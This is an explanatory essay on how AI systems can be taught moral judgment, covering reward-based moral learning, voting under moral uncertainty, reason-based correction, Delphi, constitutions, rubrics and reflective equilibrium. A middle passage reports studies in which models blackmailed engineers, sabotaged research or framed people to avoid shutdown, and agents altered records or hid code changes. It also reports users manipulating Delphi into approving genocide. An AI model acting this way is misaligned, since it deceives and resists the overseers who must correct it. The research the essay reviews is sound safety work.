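The push gets the worst score under one ranking and the best under the other. Under the first ranking, two extra deaths lower the score by only 0.002, so a robot with a nearly perfect score may have let people die when it could have saved them.

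Rosen and colleagues trained learners by several methods. On the standard lever problem, with minimising harm to humans ranked first, a learner rewarded only for the task scored 0.037, well below the 0.297 for random moves. A learner whose reward also included a penalty for breaking the norms scored 0.935, and this method scored highest in every scenario they reported. In one scenario involving self-sacrifice, however, its score of 0.996 was only slightly above the 0.955 for random moves.

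The penalties and the moral score came from the same ranking, so a high score shows that a learner has followed the ranking it was given. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking also can't represent a dilemma in which two norms have equal force.

### Dividing belief between theories

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right can use several. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) proposes training an agent on several theories at once and giving each a *credence*, the designer's degree of belief in it. The simplest method multiplies each theory's score for an action by its credence and adds the results.

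Suppose a designer has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty theory. Acting means placing the call to the mother, and refraining means letting her keep asking for her son. Under utilitarianism, acting scores −1 and refraining scores −5. Under the duty theory, acting scores −10, because the call deceives her, and refraining scores 0.

Acting: 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−10) = −4.6

Refraining: 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0 = −3.0

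The program should refrain. But suppose the designer had written the duty theory on a scale half as large, with −5 for acting and 0 for refraining. The duty theory would be the same, because the numbers would still rank its options in the same way and in the same proportions. The totals would not be:

Acting: 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−5) = −2.6

Refraining: 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0 = −3.0

Now the program should place the call. The verdict reverses in this way whenever the designer multiplies the duty theory's scores by less than 0.6. To choose the right scale, she would have to know how much comfort makes up for a lie, which neither theory specifies. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that the two theories may have no common scale.

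*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* proposes that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, whatever the scale of its scores, and uses voting systems to achieve this. In *Nash voting*, a separate sub-agent represents each theory, and all sub-agents get the same budget of votes to spend over an episode. At each step, each sub-agent can vote for or against any action. The program weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total.

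Nash voting encourages sub-agents to vote tactically. A sub-agent that only slightly prefers one action may still spend its whole budget on it, so a compromise that is no sub-agent's favourite can't win. For example, the program couldn't offer to read the mother an old letter from her son, even if that was the second choice under both theories and nearly as good as the first. A sub-agent also has no reason to save its votes when little is at stake for its theory in the whole episode.

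*Variance voting* removes the tactics by calculating the votes from the theories' scores:

vote for an action = credence × (Q − average Q) / σ

Here Q is the expected total score under the theory if the agent takes the action and then follows its current policy. The average is over the available actions, and σ measures how far the theory's scores typically fall from that average.

If the call is the only decision the program faces, the utilitarian scores of −1 and −5 have an average of −3 and a spread of 2. Acting gets a utilitarian vote of 0.6 × 2 / 2, or 0.6. The duty theory's scores of −10 and 0 have an average of −5 and a spread of 5, which gives acting a vote of 0.4 × (−5) / 5, or −0.4. Acting wins with a total of 0.2 against −0.2 for refraining. Halving the duty theory's scores also halves their spread, so the result stays the same.

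But when the spread comes from a single decision between two options, the theory with the higher credence always wins, no matter how much is at stake under the other. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore calculate the spread over all the situations the agent encounters. Suppose the call is one of four decisions, and in the other three the duty theory's scores for the two options are only 2 points apart. The utilitarian scores are 4 points apart in all four. The duty theory's variance is then (25 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 7, and its spread is about 2.65. Its vote against the call grows to 0.4 × 5 / 2.65, or about 0.76, which outweighs the utilitarian vote of 0.6, so the program refrains.

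This respects the high stakes under the duty theory, but oddly, the verdict on the call changed because of what else the program does. If the company also used the program for refunds, the program might have to treat the mother differently, although nothing about her had changed.

Some awkwardness of this sort may be unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that when there are more than two options, no voting system without an element of chance can meet three conditions: no single voter dictates every result, no option wins when everyone prefers another, and adding an irrelevant option does not change which of the existing ones wins. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents in simple versions of the trolley problem and found that uncertainty could curb the extreme behaviour that comes from commitment to a single theory. But a designer or a survey had to supply the credences, and nothing the agents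 experienced could change them.

### What a reward number can mean

The scaling problem arises partly because it is unclear what a moral score of −10 measures. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, approach this by distinguishing between kinds of moral terms. Goodness and the strength of a reason come in degrees, but rightness and wrongness do not, on the standard view the paper adopts. A reward of −10 can therefore mean that the call is bad to some degree, or that there is a reason of some strength against it, but not that the call is wrong.

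Knoks and Slavkovik instead propose that if a reward function represents morality, an action is right by that standard when it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward overall. Telling the mother that an earlier call was faked might earn a negative reward at that moment because it upsets her, but still be part of that policy.

A single number also leaves room for only one kind of moral reason. Knoks and Slavkovik use the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and passes a drowning child on the way. Saving the child is clearly right, but the promise still counts for something, which helps explain why the person should apologise to the friend. If the rescue adds 100 to the reward and the broken promise subtracts 5, the learner receives 95 and cannot tell from that total that anyone is owed an apology. If the learner explained its choice by saying it had maximised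 its reward, it would not have given a reason for that choice.

They apply this analysis to three earlier systems. In "Cake or Death", a deliberately absurd example by David Abel and colleagues, a program doesn't know whether the ethical act is baking a cake for three people or killing them. The best policy is to ask a companion first. If the companion says killing is ethical, the program kills all three and earns a reward of 3. Killing them is right by the standard of that reward function, and the program can't object to the companion's answer about which theory is in force.

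Noothigattu and colleagues trained a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, a restriction that represented ethical behaviour. The program learned the restriction from demonstrations, and the reward it inferred from them mixed moral penalties with ordinary game points. Knoks and Slavkovik object that this leaves no separate standard for calling the program's behaviour moral.

They prefer the approach of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who give the learner a separate reward for each value and rank the values. This allows for several kinds of reasons, but the ranking is the same in every situation, even though how much a value matters can depend on the situation. For example, a child's welfare matters more than a promise when the child is drowning, and perhaps less when the child only wants an ice cream. The same objection applies to the fixed rankings in *MoralityGym*.

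### Rewarding character instead of single acts

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) criticises both rules and rewards using virtue ethics. It argues that rules work badly in ambiguous or changing situations because designers have to write them in advance, and that a single reward hides the trade-offs between values and encourages reward hacking. It favours training stable dispositions, such as honesty, that persist when incentives and partners change.

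The kindness reward in the prisoner's dilemma reinforces each cooperative move, so cooperation during training doesn't show whether the learner would keep cooperating without the reward. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest testing this by changing the incentives or replacing the learner's partners and measuring how much of its good behaviour remains.

One of the training methods they discuss starts from a pattern of virtuous behaviour and penalises the learner for departing from it:

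objective = expected reward − λ × average squared difference from the virtuous pattern

Suppose the pattern is to be honest 90% of the time, and the reward is 1 for lying and 0 for honesty. If p is the learner's chance of being honest and λ is the weight on the penalty for departing from the pattern, the objective is (1 − p) − λ(p − 0.9)², which is highest when p = 0.9 − 1/(2λ). The learner is honest 40% of the time when λ is 1 and 80% of the time when λ is 5. A large enough λ keeps it close to the pattern even though lying earns more reward.

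Researchers have tried this only in a very simple game with a single agent, and Ghasemi and Crowley's wider proposals are a research plan without experimental results. Ghasemi and Crowley also want learners to acquire virtues by observing imperfect examples, and to have a separate reward for each virtue. But they concede that standard reinforcement learning may still reduce all moral guidance to a single number, as the formula above does.

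They also admit that a virtuous pattern is hard to write for complex problems. For the telephone call, the designer would have to decide how often a virtuous program would agree to deceive the mother, which is the question the widow asked.

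## Learning from teachers who judge case by case

A designer who can't decide in advance how often a virtuous program would deceive the mother could let the program answer the widow and then correct it. Parents often teach this way. They tell a child who has laughed at a classmate's stammer that she shouldn't have, and why, without having listed every unkind act beforehand. A teacher like this is a judge in the earlier sense, someone who can assess a response after seeing it. Explaining the correction also gives the learner information that a score doesn't.

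### A robot, a bridge and a moral judge

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) designed a learner that accepts corrections accompanied by reasons. Their example is a grid with land to the north and south, water in between and a narrow bridge across it. A robot has to deliver a package from the north shore to the south shore as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall off the bridge, and the robot pushes a person into the water if it moves onto that person's square. Anyone in the water drowns after a while unless the robot pulls them out.

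A reward for fast delivery gives the robot no reason to stop for anyone. A designer could add penalties for pushing people and rewards for rescuing them, but the sizes of those numbers would settle in advance when the robot should push one person in order to save another. Baum and colleagues keep the delivery reward and add a separate list of rules, which they call a *reason theory*. Each rule links a morally relevant fact to an obligation, such as "if someone is drowning, rescue them", and some rules can have priority over others. The list starts empty. At every step, the following happens:

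1. The robot notes which morally relevant facts hold.
2. It finds the rules that those facts trigger. If no move is compatible with all of them, it follows the rule with priority, or chooses at random if neither has priority.
3. It excludes every move that conflicts with the obligations it has chosen, and its ordinary delivery policy picks one of the remaining moves.
4. If the move was wrong, a *moral judge* names the obligation the robot violated and the fact that was the reason for it. Otherwise the judge gives no feedback.
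5. The robot adds a rule linking that fact to that obligation, unless it already has one, and gives it priority over the rules it has just followed.

Three corrections could teach the robot everything it needs for the bridge.

| Facts | What the robot does | Judge's correction | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is drowning | Continues its delivery | Rescue, because someone is drowning | New rule: drowning → rescue |
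| Someone is on the bridge | Pushes the person off | Wait, because someone is on the bridge | New rule: on the bridge → wait |
| Both, and the person on the bridge blocks the way to the rescue | Waits, after a random choice | Rescue, because someone is drowning | Rescue has priority over waiting |

Baum and colleagues work through the last row in detail. The robot has both rules but no priority between them, and it happens to choose to wait, which excludes moving south onto the bridge. The judge tells it it should have rescued the person in the water because that person was drowning. The robot already has this rule, so only the priority changes. From then on it goes to the rescue whenever the two obligations conflict, even if it may push someone off the bridge on the way.

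Nobody had to prepare a verdict on this dilemma before it arose, so the design avoids part of premise 2, that someone must specify success beforehand. But after the robot acts, the judge has to name the right response rather than just grade the robot's, and so needs to know both the answer and the reason for it.

Dargasz (2025) built a first working version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. In her design, a rescue is a task with a definite end, and it is easy to check whether someone is out of the water. A separate network can therefore learn to rescue people by reinforcement, for example with a reward of 1 for each completed rescue. Not pushing people is a constraint, so a filter blocks moves that are too likely to violate it. The judge's corrections determine which obligation the robot has, and reinforcement learning teaches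 it how to carry out a rescue.

In her initial experiments, the robot learned its rules from corrections and acted on them. The experiments show that a learner can learn a judge's reasons, but because the judge was a program that applied rules written in advance, they don't test whether anyone could judge a case that was new to them too. Baum and colleagues also left inconsistent feedback for later work. If a second judge told the robot that it should have waited because someone was on the bridge, each rule would have priority over the other.

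### A fact the judge never named

A learned rule applies to every case with the same morally relevant facts. The robot will rescue a drowning person whether the river is wide or narrow and wherever the package has to go. Dargasz calls this *moral robustness*, meaning that morally irrelevant changes in a situation don't cause morally significant changes in behaviour. The robot can therefore handle new cases of a familiar kind. It can also handle some new combinations, because it follows two separately learned rules together whenever a single move can satisfy both.

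Reasons also help with the promise cases, in which the harm rule and the release rule both fitted all 50 verdicts. If a grader had said that Ana could break her promise to Ben *because* this prevented harm, the learner would have had grounds to prefer the harm rule without seeing a case where the two rules led to different verdicts. But people rarely list everything their verdict depends on, and a grader who mentions only the injured cyclist may be assuming that Ben wouldn't mind.

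The robot ignores any relevant fact that the judge has never named. In Dargasz's example, a robot that hasn't yet learned that drowning is a reason for a rescue passes a person in the water and carries on with its delivery. A correction will change what it does next time, but it comes too late for that person. The robot also doesn't hesitate or ask for help, because it treats a case that triggers no rule as one with nothing moral at stake.

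The problem is worse if the robot can't detect the fact at all, because the judge has to choose her reason from the facts the robot can represent. Suppose the company's program can recognise deception and distress but has no category for the wishes of the dead. A judge who objects to the telephone call because the son never agreed to the use of his voice can't enter that reason. If she enters "deception" instead, the program will apply her objection to cases of deception that have nothing to do with the wishes of the dead.

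Priorities can carry over to too many cases in the same way. Dargasz notes that people's intuitions about the bridge dilemma may depend on how likely the robot is to push the person off, how badly the fall would hurt them, and whether a rescue would still be possible later. Unless designers represent these as additional facts, a correction given when a push was unlikely will also apply when a push is certain.

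### Learning from a crowd

One judge can't correct a system with millions of users, so developers train models on large collections of verdicts. The best-known attempt is Delphi, a language model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues first released in 2021 and described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations, gathered from crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online. Delphi learned by imitating these judgments, but a similar model could serve as a reward model for training another model.

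Delphi extended the crowd's verdicts to many situations outside its training data. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. In tests, people accepted more than 90% of its verdicts. Yet members of the public who tried the early version soon got it to approve of genocide by adding that it would make everybody happy. In the training examples, phrases like that probably appeared mostly with acceptable acts, much as Guarini's early network had linked Jack and Jill's names with particular verdicts. A high average acceptance rate can hide such failures, and it measures only agreement with a crowd.

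How far a learner can extend its teachers' verdicts depends partly on whether it groups actions as they do. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, used people's morality ratings of 50 described actions as rewards. In each of 1,000 rounds, a learner saw ten of the actions, picked one and received a reward close to its rating. A fixed table determined how similar the learner treated the actions as being, so it could learn only how good or bad each action was.

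For a simple case with two rated actions and one unrated action, Wynn and colleagues derive this prediction:

predicted rating = c × (y₁ + y₂) / (v + s)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the known ratings, s is the similarity between the two rated actions, c is the similarity of the new action to each of them, and v is the constant similarity of any action to itself. Suppose people rate two lies −3 and −2, v is 1 and s is 0.5. If the teachers see the telephone call as quite similar to both lies, with c at 0.6, their ratings imply a rating of −2 for the call. A learner that assigns little similarity, with c at 0.2, predicts about −0.7 from the same two ratings, even though it rates both lies correctly.

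In their experiments, learners picked up the ratings faster when their similarity judgments were closer to people's. They also chose fewer actions that people considered bad and did better on actions they had received no feedback about. The pattern held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. But a learner that shares the teachers' sense of similarity also becomes better at predicting their mistaken verdicts. If the teachers wrongly treat the telephone call as just another lie, the learner will too.

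### Written principles and rubrics

A company can also write its principles down and have a model apply them to each case. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model first answered harmful requests, then criticised and rewrote its answers using the principles, and learned from the rewritten versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and those comparisons trained a reward model for reinforcement learning. People still wrote the principles, but they no longer had to label which answers were harmful.

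The early principles were mostly a sentence or two long. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is far longer. It explains how Claude should weigh different considerations and why, and contains only a few absolute prohibitions. Such a document can guide a verdict on a case its writers never imagined, but whoever interprets it may read it too strictly or too loosely. Checking whether a model follows it is also hard. A project published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and the equivalent document from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, into 197. The researchers did this because it was unclear how well models follow these documents when someone pressures them over a long conversation.

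Rubrics make the standard more specific. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about them should include or avoid. For the widow's question, a rubric might give points for noticing that the mother can't consent and take points away for assuring the widow that nobody will be hurt. Two answers with opposite recommendations could both score well, so a rubric can reward careful moral reasoning even if its writers don't know, or don't agree on, the right verdict.

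But experts who write a rubric have to think of the relevant considerations for each scenario beforehand, so an answer earns nothing for a good point that none of them thought of. Optimising against a rubric can also keep raising the score after the answers have stopped improving, as happened with the medical questions in *Rubric Dropout*.

### Training on reasons instead of behaviour

Anthropic's experiments give the clearest comparison of the two kinds of teaching. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional tests, the model sometimes tried to reach a goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

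The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant that faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. Although the examples closely resembled the tests, misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then produced new examples by instructing the assistant to think about things like honesty and its own uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved as well in these examples as in the first set, but it more often discussed the ethical reasons for its choice. Training on the new examples reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

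A third set of examples was much less like the tests. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, whereas in the tests the model itself faced the dilemma and could act on its decision. Training on this set matched the best results from the test-like examples using about a twenty-eighth as much text. It also led to the least misaligned behaviour on a broader assessment of the model's conduct. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

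The advice went through several drafts. In the last step, Claude checked each answer against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, so nearly all the benefit depended on how well the answers applied the principles.

Most of these experiments used supervised learning, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same scenarios with suitable rewards. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons, because the instructions to the assistant also encouraged openness and deference to people. More importantly, there was little doubt about the right answer. The difficulty was getting a model to refrain from blackmail in a setting its safety training hadn't covered. The results are good evidence that reasons help a model apply a settled moral judgment in new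 situations, but much weaker evidence about cases like the telephone call, where the judgment itself is in dispute. Even settled judgments don't carry over to every situation. In later case studies of simulated workplaces, Anthropic found agents altering records and hiding a change to code.

An outside team got less encouraging results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested a method Anthropic also uses, in which a model is trained on many documents about its intended principles before it learns from examples. The models chose which ship to send on a trading voyage. The documents described a charter of seven rules, but the later examples demonstrated only five. Models followed those five almost perfectly with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26%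 to 37% in a smaller one, Gemma 27B. The gain shrank when the documents described the two rules without demonstrating them.

In another test, the examples fitted both the charter and a policy of maximising profit, much as the promise cases fitted two rules. After reading about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed it in 90% of the cases where the two differed. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, compliance fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so only asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

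Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. With a different model and examples that again fitted both motives, the documents increased charter-following by 34% after supervised training but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter to narrow the options and then chose the profitable ship anyway.

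The subject matter may partly explain the contrast with Anthropic's results. Baines and colleagues invented the trading world so that models couldn't draw on earlier associations. Claude had already learned from a great deal of human writing about blackmail and betrayal, and the examples with reasons may have worked because they drew on that writing. A new moral case could resemble either experiment, depending on how much of what matters in it is already familiar to the model. Baines and colleagues also caution that their methods may differ from those AI companies use.

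### Whether a pupil can surpass its teacher

A learner can judge better than its teachers if their mistakes are random. Suppose a tired nurse grades 25 cases that fall under the same rule, and each verdict has an independent 80% chance of being right. There is a more than 99.9% chance that most of her verdicts will be right. A learner that looks for one rule to cover all 25 cases will probably find the right one, even though the nurse got about five wrong. But if she always marks down answers that contradict a doctor, the learner will pick up that pattern too, and more verdicts from her will only confirm it.

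Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training strong language models on the answers of weaker ones. They measured how much of the difference in ability the pupil recovered:

share recovered = (pupil's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the pupil 75%, and the same strong model 85% after training on correct answers, the pupil has recovered 15 of the 25 percentage points between the teacher and the strong model, or 60% of the gap. On language tasks that included ethics questions, pupils regularly did better than their teachers. With a method that encouraged the pupil to keep its own answer when it was confident, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on these tasks, although its teacher was a model at the level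 of the much weaker GPT-2. When pupils had to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, as a reward model does, ordinary training on the weak teacher's answers recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

A later theoretical result helps explain when a pupil improves. Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions,

pupil's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between pupil and teacher

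where all three quantities are average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the trained pupil still differs from the teacher by 0.05, the pupil's error is at most 0.15. One condition is that the correct answers are among the patterns the pupil is able to learn. The pupil then improves to the extent that it *can't* reproduce the teacher's mistakes. If it can copy them perfectly, the disagreement is zero and the theorem guarantees no improvement. A nurse's occasional slips follow no pattern and are hard to copy, while a prejudice is often a very simple pattern.

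In Anthropic's experiments, a model could be its own teacher. Claude Sonnet 4 improved after training on advice it had written and then revised using the constitution. This was possible because revising an answer with the constitution at hand is easier than behaving well unprompted. Training taught the model to give such answers without help, but the standard for them still came from the people who wrote the constitution.

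All these researchers could compare the pupil with correct answers, or at least with an uncontroversial standard. If a program disagreed with all its teachers about the telephone call, their verdicts couldn't show whether it had surpassed them.

### Right by luck

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, objects to learning from teachers even when the system reaches the right verdicts. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from the people it talked to. It was repeating hateful remarks within hours, and Microsoft withdrew it the same day. If kinder people had talked to it, a chatbot like Tay would have said better things, but only because of who those people happened to be. Olson argues that any system that learns its values purely from data, including Delphi, can be right only by luck.

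Experiments in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) show how easily people learn this way too. Participants had to decide which of two groups of hostages to save. Each group appeared as the face of a die, with figures of people inside the dots. Both groups always contained the same number of people, but one die had fewer dots with more people in each. The computer marked the die with fewer dots as correct for some participants and the die with more dots as correct for others. Both sets of participants learned their rule well over 30 choices with feedback, and they kept to it in 20 further choices without feedback. They learned opposite "moral" rules from opposite feedback, even though the number of dots didn't make either group more worth saving.

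A second experiment, with 240 new participants, shows a limit to this kind of learning. After the same training, participants chose between two groups of hostages of different sizes. Some had learned to choose the die with more dots, but now the die with fewer dots had more people on it. They saved the larger group in 66% of choices on average, compared with 96% for participants whose rule pointed to the larger group and 89% for those who had never received feedback. The arbitrary rule still had some influence, but people also had a standard of their own, which limited what the feedback could teach them. Some may also have assumed that the rule was meant only for groups of equal size.

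Olson wants machines to have a standard like this. He proposes giving them a few very general moral principles, such as the worth of a human being, and having them justify what they learn by connecting it to those principles. A machine should then keep its view that hitting people with a bat is wrong, even if people's expectations change. Conventions don't need a basis in these principles. Wearing a suit to a meeting is appropriate only because people expect it, so a machine should change its view if the expectation changes.

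Olson turns this difference between conventions and moral matters into a test. Developers first train a system on correct verdicts, then ask it whether various acts are permissible and why. Next they train it on a second set with the verdicts reversed, including supposed exceptions such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop", and ask again. The system should change its verdicts on conventions but keep its verdicts on moral matters. If it changes both, it was only repeating its training data. Olson also recommends letting the system answer that it is uncertain.

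Being taught reasons helps a system with only part of this test. Asked why it went to the rescue, the bridge robot could answer that someone was drowning, whereas Delphi's verdict on the bear gives no such reason. But the robot accepts any reason the judge gives. If the judge told it to push people off the bridge because they were in the way, it would add that rule just as readily, so it acted well only because its judge happened to give good reasons. The trading models suggest that principles taught through documents can be just as fragile, since 164 contrary examples were enough to reverse what a model did. However, a shipping charter is closer to a convention than to a basic moral principle, so reversing position on it isn't clearly a failure by Olson's standard.

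Reasons reduce how much luck a learner needs. A pupil that learns five reasons instead of memorising 1,000 verdicts depends on its teacher for only five things, which people can inspect much more easily. A false reason is also easier to expose, because it has implications for other cases. For example, the judge who wants people pushed off the bridge for being in the way would presumably not want the robot to run them over on the shore for the same reason.

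Olson recognises that his own proposal faces the same difficulty. The designers who write the first principles into a machine are also teachers, and the machine accepts those principles on their authority. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of a particular society, but he leaves the objection open. The reply is not strong, because "obey those in power" is also abstract. His test also doesn't distinguish a good principle from a firmly held bad one. A machine that could never give up the principle that deception is always wrong would pass the test but couldn't learn from a case that showed the principle to be mistaken.

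Getting a good teacher by luck doesn't always prevent knowledge either. A girl who learns the capital of Mongolia from an accurate atlas knows it, even if the shop nearly sold her a bad one. But if she can notice when maps contradict each other or the coastline in front of her, she is in a better position than a reader who can't tell good atlases from bad. A moral learner with the same ability could reject some of what a bad teacher told it. The hostage experiment suggests that people have this ability to some degree, because they already cared about saving lives before anyone taught them to count dots.

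## Checking a new judgment against what the learner already believes

A program could check a new moral judgment against what it already believes, as the people in the hostage experiment did. If it were rewarded when the two fit well, every new case would provide a training signal, and nobody would have to supply a moral theory or a judgment about the case.

Beliefs are *consistent* if they could all be true together. They are *coherent* to the degree that they are consistent and also support one another. "Whales are mammals" and "the call deceives the mother" are consistent, but neither is a reason to believe the other. "The call deceives the mother" does support "the call wrongs her" if the learner also believes that deceiving people usually wrongs them.

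John Rawls based a method for ethics on this idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person starts from her *considered judgments*, which she makes when she is well informed, isn't upset and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other, continuing until her principles and judgments agree. Rawls called this agreement *reflective equilibrium*.

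In a *narrow* reflective equilibrium, someone finds principles that match her initial judgments and makes only minor corrections to those judgments. In a *wide* one, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, such as theories about psychology and what a person is. She may give up any of the judgments she started with. Rawls and Norman Daniels, who developed the method, both favoured the wide version.

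Daniels added that the background theories need some independent support. Suppose a program judges the telephone call acceptable and adopts the principle that comforting lies are permissible. It then justifies the principle with a theory that people with dementia have no interest in the truth, but the theory's only support is the judgment about the call. The theory therefore gives no further reason to accept the principle. A study of what people with dementia say they want to know would provide separate evidence about the theory.

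### A doctor who hides a prognosis

Suppose a learner believes that kind lies are permissible and also that deceiving people for their own good is wrong. It has applied the first belief to compliments on bad haircuts and the second to officials who hide a drug's risks so that patients won't worry, but it has never applied both to the same case. Then it has to judge a doctor who tells a dying woman that her scan was clear, to spare her fear. The lie is kind, but it also deceives her for her own good, so the learner's beliefs imply that it is both permissible and wrong.

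The learner has to change something, and it has several ways to do so.

| Revision | Verdict on the doctor | Effect on other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kind lies are permissible only about trivial things | Wrong | The haircut compliment is still permissible |
| No kind lie is permissible | Wrong | The haircut compliment is wrong too |
| Kind lies and deceiving people for their own good are both wrong if the person would want the truth, and otherwise both permissible | Depends on the patient | Officials may deceive patients who would rather not know |
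| Deceiving people for their own good is permissible | Permissible | Officials may hide the drug's risks |

The revision in every row removes the contradiction. The learner might choose the one that disturbs the fewest of its other beliefs, but then the result depends on what those beliefs are. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Dennis Novack and colleagues asked doctors in Rochester, New York, similar questions in the late 1970s, and 97% preferred to tell. A program that had learned medical ethics from the first group would probably have kept its judgment that the doctor's lie was acceptable and dropped its objection to deception. The same program trained on the second group would have done the reverse.

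Further reflection may not settle the matter. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong that recommends reflective equilibrium to AI developers, describes someone who would divert a trolley to save five people but wouldn't push a man in front of it. She might dismiss her reluctance to push as a leftover from human evolution. But evolution may also explain why she wants to save the greater number, so the same argument would count against that judgment too.

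### Reversing every verdict

A simple calculation shows how little coherence may settle. Let v be +1 if the learner judges an act permissible and −1 if it judges the act wrong. For each pair of cases, let w be +1 if the learner should judge them alike, −1 if it should judge them differently, and 0 if they are unrelated. A program could then score a set of verdicts like this:

coherence score = sum over all pairs of w × v₁ × v₂

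If a nurse steals a patient's ring, a carer steals a patient's cash, and a porter returns a lost ring to its owner, the two thefts should get the same verdict and the return should get a different one.

| Verdicts | Ring theft | Cash theft | Returned ring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1 | −1 | +1 | 3 |
| Reversed | +1 | +1 | −1 | 3 |

A learner that approves of theft and condemns honesty also gets the highest possible score, three. Reversing both verdicts in a pair leaves their product unchanged, since (−v₁) × (−v₂) = v₁ × v₂. Adding more cases would therefore not distinguish this learner from one with the opposite verdicts. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner and reward function cancelled out in the same way.

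The difficulty also arises in practice. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 to find out what a language model takes to be true by fitting a simple classifier, called a probe, to its internal activity without any labels. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives the penalty that the probe has to minimise:

penalty = (q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)²

Here q is the probability the probe gives to a claim, and q′ is the probability it gives to the claim's negation. The first term is small if the two add up to 1, and the second is small if the probe is decisive. The penalty is 0.01 whether the probe gives 0.9 to "theft is wrong" and 0.1 to its negation, or the reverse. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used this method as a comparison in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, they had to report the accuracy of whichever direction did better, because the penalty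 doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true".

Some relations between cases no longer hold when the verdicts are reversed. If a white lie is wrong, then a malicious lie is wrong too, but the malicious lie can be wrong when the white lie is permissible. Reversing that last pair of verdicts would make the white lie wrong and the malicious lie permissible, which breaks the rule. However, the learner could still satisfy the rule by approving of both lies or condemning both. The rule also contains the moral belief that malice makes a lie worse, so comparing the cases does not by itself establish which lie is worse.

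One trusted verdict can be enough to fix the direction. If the learner has good reason to trust its verdict on the stolen ring, the comparisons settle the other two verdicts. A group of cases with no link to the ring would need its own trusted verdict. The comparisons also have to be right, and people disagree about the one for the telephone call. Some think the call is like any other lie told for money, and others think it is like singing to a frightened child.

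### Whether agreement among beliefs is evidence

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a related objection in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010). They imagined someone who holds, as a considered judgment, that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. She is calm and well informed, and has nothing to gain. If she adjusts her principles and other judgments to fit, she can reach reflective equilibrium, but that hardly seems to justify her belief. Kelly and McGrath suggest that the method should start only from judgments that are already reasonable. Justification would then depend in large part on the starting judgments, not just on the process of adjusting them.

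Defenders have replied that a scientist who will never give up creationism can also follow scientific procedure and reach absurd conclusions, and nobody blames the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that screening out bad judgments in advance would require moral standards, which may conflict with the theories people accept after reflection. This is a fair defence of the method as a way for people to think, but it is less useful to a developer, who needs to know whether her program has a similar mistaken belief that it will never give up.

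Erik Olsson's objection in *Against Coherence* (2005) is about probability. People often take agreement as a sign of truth, as when several witnesses name the same thief. If five independent judgments agree on a yes-or-no question, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the chance that they are right depends on how reliable each judgment is.

| Chance that each judgment is right | Chance that five agreeing judgments are right |
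|---|---|
| 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 88% |

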